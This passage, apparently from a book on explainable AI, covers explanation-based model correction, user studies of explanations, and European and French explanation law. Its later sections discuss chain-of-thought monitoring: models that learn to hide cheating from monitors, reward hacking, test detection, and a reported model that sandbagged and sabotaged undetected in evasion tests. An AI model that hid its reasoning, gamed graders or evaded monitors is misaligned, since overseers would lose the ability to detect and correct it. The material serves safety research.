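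A correction can also lower the measured accuracy. A fall is expected if the test data contain the same misleading clue, as with the agar, but it can also mean that the penalty has damaged something useful. Schramowski and colleagues tried the penalty on five kinds of object from the collection that contained the tagged horses. The network stopped relying on the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. About a fifth of the horse pictures in that collection have a tag. If horses made up a fifth of the test pictures, tagged horses would be only about 4 per cent of them, so losing the tag could hardly account for the whole fall. The penalty may have removed some real ability, but only a test on pictures without tags could show whether the correction was worthwhile.

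A simpler repair than changing the loss may work just as well. Schramowski and colleagues ran another test with misleading squares, on pictures of clothes. They added copies of each training picture with the correct label but random values in the square. A network trained on these copies learns that the square doesn't predict the label. The method needs no access to the network's gradients, so it works with any kind of model.

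| Correction | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| One extra copy of each picture | 82% |
| Three extra copies | 85% |
| Five extra copies | 85% |
| Penalty in the loss | 85% |

With three copies, changing the data worked as well as the penalty. In both cases, a simulated user who never made mistakes told the program which pixels were misleading. The result supports acting on an explanation, but gives no reason to prefer building it into the loss over changing the data.

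The sugar beet team had simple alternatives too. They already needed the outline of each leaf to mark the background, and they could have used it to blank out the agar in every picture, in training and in use, so that no network could rely on it. The table above compares the retrained network only with an uncorrected one. Better still, though more expensive, they could have prepared new samples in which the agar looked the same under healthy and infected leaves. For CibNav's developers, similarly, better accident records would have dealt with the inspectors' complaint more directly than any change to the training.

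### Comparing the repairs

A useful experiment would compare different ways of correcting the same known fault. With the sugar beet, one team could use the penalty, a second could blank out the agar, a third could add copies with altered backgrounds, and a fourth could collect new photographs. Each team should have the same budget for the biologist's time, computing and laboratory work. Comparing their networks with one trained on the original photographs, without any correction, would show how much each correction achieved.

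Another laboratory should then photograph new leaves, some still on the plant, and test all five networks on them. Each team should train its network several times, because small differences between single runs could be due to chance. If the penalty worked best, developers would have a reason to use explanations in training as well as in looking for faults. If blanking out the agar worked equally well, the heatmaps would still have led to the discovery, but the penalty would have added nothing.

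The organisers should repeat this with other kinds of fault, since Weber and colleagues found that success varies widely. At least one should resemble CibNav's missing accident reports, which nobody could correct by marking part of the input as irrelevant.

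## Whether lay people are helped by an explanation given at the end

Unlike developers who discover a fault in their model, a taxpayer or patient who receives a plain-language explanation usually cannot change the data, the training or the model itself. In Pégny's two cases without machine learning, the French housing tax and the heart-transplant score, anyone can look up the rules, so any trouble people have understanding them cannot be caused by a black box.

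### What people asked about the housing tax

The housing tax started from an official estimate of what a home would fetch in rent. The calculation subtracted allowances for circumstances such as low income, disability and dependent relatives, then multiplied the remainder by a rate the local authority had chosen. Etalab, the French government's open-data team, held two workshops to explain the calculation, one with its own staff and one with people who help the public use digital services. The organisers compared the calculation to a recipe and asked participants to guess the ingredients.

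Listing the inputs to the tax calculation was not enough. People could still ask why the calculation ignored public transport, or where an input came from. The government estimated the rental values, and two similar homes could have very different ones, so a taxpayer could follow every later step without understanding the rental value the calculation started from.

Pégny himself also asks why the rules use the fixed numbers they do. For example, he asks why the special allowance for taxpayers in overseas territories was, by his figure, 50 per cent rather than 60. He separates the choice of which facts to use ("variable selection") from the choice of numbers such as rates and thresholds ("value setting"). Someone can agree that living overseas should lower the tax and still object to the amount. He found no explanation of these numbers in the public documentation.

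Online simulators help with a different kind of question. A member of parliament who had complained that he could not predict how moving house would affect his bill could enter a new address to find out. A tax official told the same hearing that complaints about the calculation had stopped once simulators were available. But there had only ever been one or two a year, usually from retired mathematics professors, so Pégny doubts that the lack of complaints shows people understand the calculation. Most may have given up trying.

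### The words and numbers in the heart score

The heart score has the opposite problem. Its code is simple, but many of its inputs are medical measurements. Suppose a patient learns that her score would have been different if her glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, had been on the other side of a threshold. This counterfactual is short and matches the code exactly, but it is useless to her until someone explains what her kidneys have to do with her heart.

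The score uses about 40 variables, and surgeons who work with it typically remember between 10 and 20. Doctors cope by grouping the variables under headings such as heart health and compatibility with the donor. A lay explanation needs headings too, but suitable ones may not exist yet for a machine learning model with unfamiliar inputs.

Patients under 18 get priority because 18 is the age of majority in French law, and the limit has no particular medical meaning. Statisticians tuned other numbers in the score to make it perform better. A doctor knows this, but to a patient such numbers seem to come from nowhere, and they have no obvious everyday equivalent.

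Pégny learned many of the reasons for the design by interviewing Christian Jacquelinet, the doctor in charge of the score. An earlier version gave priority to minors, which left patients aged 18 to 25 at a disadvantage, so the designers gave that younger group priority over older patients too. An earlier system had a special procedure for emergencies, which the designers dropped after less critical patients died more often than critical ones. A patient who asks why the most urgent case does not automatically come first needs to hear this history, which cannot be learned by querying the finished program.

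These cases are a problem for the third step of the pipeline. The person who writes the plain-language explanation needs reasons that only the designers know, and the designers may have left or forgotten their reasons by then, so someone has to write them down during development. The person explaining the model at the end may also be the wrong person to ask. When CibNav's developer first presented his model to inspectors, nearly all their questions were about the legal reform of inspections, which he did not feel qualified to discuss.

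A defender of the pipeline can accept this with little change, because designers can record their decisions during the first step without changing the model. But the designers also have to guess which decisions people will ask about. Nobody would think to record why a tax ignores bus routes unless someone had raised the matter, and an early workshop is one way to find out what people will ask.

### When hiding the mechanism helps

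Pégny also reports a contrary finding. Inspectors ignored the rules that CibNav's developer had written out by hand, and the developer guessed that the model's inner workings distracted them from what they wanted to know, which was how much each factor counted. Pégny concludes that hiding the mechanism can be a good teaching choice. He thinks the same may hold for the housing tax, because formulas put many people off and a list of inputs in order of importance would help them more. He calls the lesson tentative, and the evidence for it is thin, since ignoring the rules doesn't show that reading them would have confused the inspectors.

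*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

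In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. This fits John-Mathews's loan experiment, in which a full points table helped people predict new results. But the people who saw the formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

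The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. The researchers considered the result far too high because the model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the American average.

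The harm was small. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, seeing the formula accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers about this apartment in the first experiment and 3 per cent in the second. By the same calculation, the two-fact formula accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in how well people guessed the model's predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This supports Hatherley and colleagues' suggestion that doctors should record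 their own judgement first.

These experiments tested readable models, so they do not show what effect LIME or SHAP would have had. They do suggest that whether to hide a model's mechanism depends on the task. A formula helps someone predict how the model will treat the next case, but it can make it harder to check whether a single prediction is sensible.

### Lay people who receive explained advice

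Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations that accompany a model's advice. They noticed a weakness in earlier experiments that had reported benefits. In one of these, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the model alone 87 per cent, and people with the model's help 75 per cent. When a model is so much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the model.

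The researchers therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words, chosen by LIME in some conditions and by one of the researchers in another. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, was a co-author.

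On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. They tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. On book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind a wrong answer raised accuracy by about 5 per cent. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust the model.

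People liked the explanations more than the results justified. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the best-rated kind of explanation found the model's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. Asking people whether an explanation helped them may therefore produce the wrong answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of feature attribution. The same caution applies there, because the participants were rating their understanding, trust and satisfaction.

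*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found a more encouraging result when lay people interpreted radiology reports with a model's help. On tasks that both the model and unaided people got wrong, seeing an explanation of the model's wrong answer moved people towards the right one, so explanations can evidently make people reconsider. It would be useful to know how these tasks differ from the beer reviews, where explanations had the opposite effect.

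### Doctors who receive explained advice

Doctors know the subject, so they should be better at noticing when a model relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw some cases without a model, three with an ordinary model's predictions, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the participants also saw explanations based on the X-ray.

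Without a model, participants were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered participants' accuracy by much more than the ordinary model raised it. With the biased model, explanations appeared to raise accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, so the trial does not show whether they helped. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left participants less accurate than they were without the model.

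University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which were a clue to the model's bias. The ship inspectors made better use of what they learned about CibNav, perhaps because they were judging a pattern across the whole model and could discuss it with the developer. A clinician seeing one patient has to notice the same kind of pattern from a single picture while also making a diagnosis.

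Other studies of medical staff give mixed results. In Senoner's experiment, highlighting helped radiologists overrule a faulty prediction. Radiologists read images for a living, unlike most of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. In a study described in the systematic review, however, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, and highlighting added little. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw highlighting, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

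Some favourable results come from studies that could not have detected harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so it would have shown a benefit even if explanations simply made people more willing to agree with the advice, right or wrong.

### What the law requires, and when

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, whether or not the explanation improves anyone's accuracy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

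The court held that the customer was entitled to know, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

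This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed, and a company can produce such a counterfactual after training a black box. But the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a merely plausible explanation, so a company that relies on post-hoc tools has to be sure they are faithful.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she considers that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right starts on 2 August 2026. The right depends on the rules that define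 high-risk systems, so anyone relying on it would need to check the amended text.

France requires more of its own administration. Much of the pressure for this came from a dispute over Admission Post-Bac, a program that assigned school-leavers to university places until 2017 and sometimes chose between them by lot. Etalab's *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2019) explains that anyone affected by an individual decision based on a public algorithm can ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what its parameters and their weights were, and what operations it carried out. The answer must be intelligible. Companies also have this right, so in principle a shipowner could use it.

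For fully automated decisions, officials must also have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain in detail how it treated the person. This requirement affects the design of the system, because the French Constitutional Council concluded from it in decision 2018-765 DC that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the responsible official's control and approval. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it must keep secret.

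This rule still allows machine learning. Officials can train a model, check it and leave it unchanged until they have checked the next version. A model that updates itself overnight from new cases would break the rule if it alone decided those cases. This particular rule does not apply to CibNav, because inspectors make the final choice of ships.

| Duty | Can an organisation meet it after training? |
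|---|---|
| EU data protection: explain the procedure actually applied | Often, if the explanation is faithful |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Largely, if someone has recorded how staff used the output |
| French law: give the parameters and their weights intelligibly | Easily for a short formula, with great difficulty for a deep network |
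| French limit on self-revising algorithms | No, because it restricts how the system may learn |

All these explanations are mainly descriptive, in Pégny's sense. An administration could meet the French duty by telling an overseas taxpayer that her allowance was 50 per cent and showing how it entered the calculation, without saying why the figure was 50 rather than 60. She might find the reason in a parliamentary debate. If a company chose a similar number for its own model, the reason may be recorded only in a developer's notes.

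### People who can change the model and people who cannot

The inspectors at CibNav used the model and could overrule its scores, and the developer was willing to revise it after hearing their objections. A shipowner is subject to the scores but can't overrule them or get the model revised. Both may receive the same sentence about length and anomalies, but they need it for different purposes.

Most of the experiments described here put participants in the inspector's position. They received advice and reached their own conclusion, so the danger was that they would follow a bad recommendation. Someone who has been refused a loan instead needs to find out whether the bank has the right facts about her, whether to appeal, and what she could change before applying again. John-Mathews's experiment came closer to her situation, but his participants only imagined a refusal and had no real records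 to correct.

Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, ask why a system should explain anything to people who can take no satisfactory action. They imagine a ride-hailing app that lets drivers reject passengers. A passenger might learn that several drivers turned her down because of where she lives or what her name suggests about her background. She can hardly change either. They still think the app owes her an explanation, especially if rejections keep making her wait longer. Knowing the reason would at least let her complain.

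People subject to a system can sometimes do more together than alone. Adenuga and Dodge describe workers for Shipt, an American grocery delivery service, which replaced a clear method of calculating pay with an opaque one. Workers sent screenshots of their pay to an independent tool, which combined them and showed the workers how their earnings had changed. No explanation of a single payment could have revealed that change. Similar efforts at DoorDash, another delivery company, led to changes in pay and tipping.

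Affected people can also influence a design before anyone uses it. According to Pégny, American associations of retired people strongly opposed a proposal to give younger patients priority for donated hearts, and the United States has no such rule. Their success also shows a risk of early involvement, since a well-organised group may secure a rule that suits its members but disadvantages patients who have nobody to speak for them.

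Developers can also consult people without acting on what they say. Adenuga and Dodge cite research in which social media users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls did anything. They compare controls that do nothing to the buttons at some pedestrian crossings. Benefit claimants might likewise be satisfied with a workshop even if the developer ignored what they said, so their satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether the workshop helped.

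A trial could measure the benefit directly. Suppose sixty local offices plan to use a model to decide which benefit claims to investigate. Researchers could randomly assign the offices to three groups, each with its own developers. In the first group, developers would consult only caseworkers. In the second, they would also show claimants a list of the planned inputs. In the third, they would show claimants an early version of the model with explanations of its scores, and would have to record how they responded to each objection. Every office would send the same kind of explanatory letter at the end.

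The researchers should then study new claimants who were not consulted. They could measure how many found an error in their records, how many successfully appealed a wrong decision, and how long corrections took. Independent investigators would also have to check a random sample of claims, including ones with low scores, to find out how often each model was wrong and whether its mistakes fell mainly on one group. Explaining the model early to the people it affects would have been worth the effort if the third group of offices did best, but asking about the inputs would have been enough if the second did equally well. Sixty offices might be too few to detect a small difference, even with many claimants at each, because all the claimants at one office share the same model.

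## Whether training on explanations ruins them as a check

When developers consult people early, how they act on the objections they hear affects how useful the model's next explanation is as a check. If training rewards the model for explanations that look right, the explanations may improve while the behaviour stays the same, just as marks can rise without much learning when a teacher drills pupils on the exam questions. The model would still have the fault, and the developers could no longer use its explanations to find it.

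### How a fault can move

The ship example shows that this needs no intention to deceive. Suppose inspectors object to the weight on length, and the developers retrain the model with a penalty for relying on length, like the one that discouraged the sugar beet network from using the agar. They also add an input, E, which is 1 for a ship with a powerful engine and 0 for any other. As in the earlier fleet, the ships with powerful engines are exactly the long ones. Training on the same accident reports can now produce

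score = 2E + 3A + 4EA

This formula gives every ship the same score as before, but it incurs no penalty because it does not include length. For a long ship with past anomalies, the Shapley value for length falls from 4 to 0. The authority would still inspect the same ships, but anyone who checked only whether the model still used length would think the correction had worked.

An inspector might notice that engine power had replaced length, because both inputs have names. Most of the numbers inside a language model have no names, so a fault that moves into them is much harder to find.

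### Changing the data, the explanation or the features

The safest response to an explanation is to change the training data. If CibNav's developers corrected the accident reports with rescue records, an explanation would have shown them where to look, but training would not use the explanation itself, so it would not push the model towards producing better-looking explanations. The same approach could work for language models. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, its expert testers felt that something was off. Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining neural networks, argues that such tools might have helped find what caused this impression, including particular training data.

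Developers who keep correcting the data until the explanation looks clean still risk ending up with a model whose remaining faults happen not to show in the explanation.

Penalising the explanation directly is more dangerous, because training then adjusts the model's weights to improve the explanation's score, and the score improves whether the model loses a fault or only the signs of it. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 programming tasks, and a monitor that reads its explanations catches 90 of those cases. After training with a penalty, the monitor flags only 10. The model may be cheating less, or it may be cheating as often as before and hiding it better.

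| | Tasks with cheating | Share the monitor catches | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| After, if the model cheats less | 11 | 90% | about 10 |
| After, if the signs disappear | 100 | 10% | 10 |

To know which model they have, the developers need a way to count the cheating that does not rely on the monitor.

Developers can also alter the internal features that an explanation identifies, for example by blocking the part of each training update that strengthens an unwanted concept. The risk depends on whether the data still favour that concept. If they do, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* says that simple blocking eventually fails because the model finds another way to represent the concept, as the ship model did with engine power. Developers would then be monitoring a feature that no longer mattered.

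### Chain of thought as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model asked to repair a program might note which test fails, guess at the cause and plan a change. This text looks like an explanation of the answer, and a monitor, usually another language model, can read it for signs of trouble.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a chain of thought may be informative. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token information passes through the network's layers in one direction. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to go through the text already written, which serves as working memory. Unlike a LIME explanation, which describes a finished computation from outside, a chain of thought can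 be part of the computation. On hard tasks, some of the information the model uses must be in the text, but on easier ones the model may write out its reasoning without needing to.

But a chain of thought is an incomplete explanation. Reasoning steps that the network can carry out internally need not appear in the text, and a model could in principle use words in ways that people misunderstand. The written steps can therefore look harmless while other reasoning determines what the model does. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a chain of thought can be plausible without being faithful.

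Reading models' reasoning has still been useful. Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit a flaw in their training, their reasoning often includes open statements of this, such as "Let's hack". Reading it can catch more misbehaviour than watching the models' actions alone. It can also show that a model has detected that it is being tested, which matters if the model behaves differently in use.

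### Keeping the reasoning from the graders

Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final answer, the reasoning affects the score only by helping to produce that answer. The reasoning may then include things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Researchers have found that models penalised for revealing such things in their reasoning can learn to hide them and keep misbehaving.

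In a paper signed by more than 40 researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Korbak and colleagues warn that keeping the reasoning from graders does not remove all pressure on it. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to please people may change the reasoning too. People who see the reasoning while rating answers may let it influence their ratings. Even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating is less visible.

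Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. If monitorability falls during training, developers might go back to an earlier version. But they do not want an absolute ban on training the reasoning. If supervising it made a model behave much better and reduced monitorability only slightly, developers might reasonably accept the loss. They also decline to say whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable.

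OpenAI aims to keep its automated graders from seeing models' chain of thought, but some have seen it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI found these cases by building a program to detect them and searching its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

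OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little harm, because seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed about the same. Redwood Research, an AI-safety non-profit, thought this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern. Its remaining worry was about rare events. If the reasoning mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be about 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to show up in either measurement. Over a very long training run, they might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning it. Redwood considered this plausible but unlikely, at roughly 3 per cent.

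The accident matters more because OpenAI relies on this check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes monitorability as a core pillar of this documentation.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that Sol scored 16.1 per cent on this kind of control and Astra scored 60.9 per cent. In tests that pushed Astra to evade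 monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's monitors missed.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text. It also says Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but as with the invented monitor above, some of the fall could come from reasoning that revealed less, to the extent that the flags depended on reading that reasoning.

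The report on Astra doesn't show that grading the reasoning caused the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) points to several other causes. Models that predict text better before further training can do more without writing steps down, and so can models with certain designs. Forkast reports that Astra uses one such design, which repeats a computation inside the network. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

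These measures are indirect. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But if OpenAI is right about the trend, keeping graders away from the reasoning protects it from only one kind of damage. Redwood Research likewise warned against focusing too much on this one rule. In another November post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for shared safety standards based partly on how well models predict text. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants companies to agree on limits they will not pass until they have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

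### The case for using a model's internals in training

If written reasoning is becoming less useful, developers have more reason to look inside the model, and some researchers want to use what they find there in training. Critics have called this "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that it could help safety a great deal and that refusing to study it would be a mistake. He does not claim to know that companies should use it on their most capable models, and he thinks it would be very awkward to fit into their current training systems.

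Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2025, are one such method. A persona vector represents a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter, as a direction in the model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find one from a written description of the trait. Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, average the internal activity for each group, and subtract:

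v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

They can then change the activity h at one layer to h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Suppose the activity consisted of two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for others. The vector v would be the difference, (2, 0), and setting α to −0.5 would change an activity of (4, 2) to (3, 2). Real models use thousands of numbers at each layer.

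The Anthropic researchers also added the flattery vector to a model's activity while training it on data that would normally make it flatter people. Because the vector already supplied the flattery, the weights did not have to change as much to produce it. The researchers removed the vector before using the model. They reported that this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas subtracting a vector after training could make a model less capable.

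This avoids the worst problem with a penalty, because nothing rewards the model for a low reading on the vector. The reading can still become unreliable, since training may change what a given direction represents. Goodfire describes this drift as perhaps the hardest problem for its methods.

Goodfire wants developers to choose what a model learns from each example. Its example is a model trained on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would improve the model's arithmetic and make it talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools divide each update into labelled parts, so a developer could in principle keep the improvement in arithmetic and discard the pirate style. The company says it has algorithms that do this without the model working around them, at least for fairly simple behaviour.

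Goodfire has also rewarded a language model for making fewer false statements, using a probe, a small program that detects signs of such statements in a network's internal activity. The probe read a copy of the model that training could not change, so the model being trained could alter the activity the probe examined only by writing different text. The model might still learn to write false statements that the probe misses, but Goodfire says the probe kept working through training on billions of tokens, even when applied to the trained model itself. Goodfire reports that the method halved the number of false statements.

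These are the company's own results, and it has a commercial interest in them. Its founders were more cautious in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* and said the techniques are immature and developers probably should not use them on frontier models yet.

### A second method as the check

Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run at every step. A test before release can use slower and more thorough methods, such as a language model that spends a long time investigating another model's internals. Korbak and colleagues propose a related comparison for chains of thought, in which researchers check whether tools that look inside the network also pick out the words a monitor flags as important.

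The second method helps only if it works in cases where the first fails. Goodfire admits that the most successful tools for studying networks share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If a model came to represent a fault in some other way, all of these tools could miss it. A tool that training has not affected can still be a poor check. In the AuditBench experiments and in Karvonen and colleagues' study, tools that read a model's internal activity often revealed little that ordinary questioning had missed.

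An outside assessor could help keep a method separate from training, for the same reason that an auditor should choose the test cases. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. Another, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. If OpenAI also used Goodfire's tools in training, it would need tools from someone else for the check.

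An experiment could show whether this separation works. Researchers could take a model that sometimes writes a test's expected answers into its code, because they can count that kind of cheating by running the code on new tests. They would leave one copy alone and try to correct three others, by changing the training data for one, penalising the written reasoning of another and altering internal features in the third. They would then check every copy for cheating with a method not used in the training.

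The researchers should compare the share of the remaining cheating that the second method catches, not the number of flags. Suppose it catches 60 per cent in the untouched copy. If it still catches about 60 per cent after the penalty, while the share caught by the monitor of written reasoning has fallen from 90 per cent to 10, the second method can serve as a check. If the second method's share has also fallen, to 15 per cent, the training has damaged both methods. If the training nearly eliminated the cheating, few cases would remain, so the researchers would need many tasks.

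They should also repeat the experiment with increasing amounts of training. Redwood Research points out that even a tiny fraction of a frontier training run may involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of this problem, so a check that still works after a small experiment might fail in a real run.

Finally, some teams should see the second method's results and retrain until their model passes. Each attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes without behaving better. Developers could learn how often they can safely use the method by counting the attempts before it stops catching cheats.
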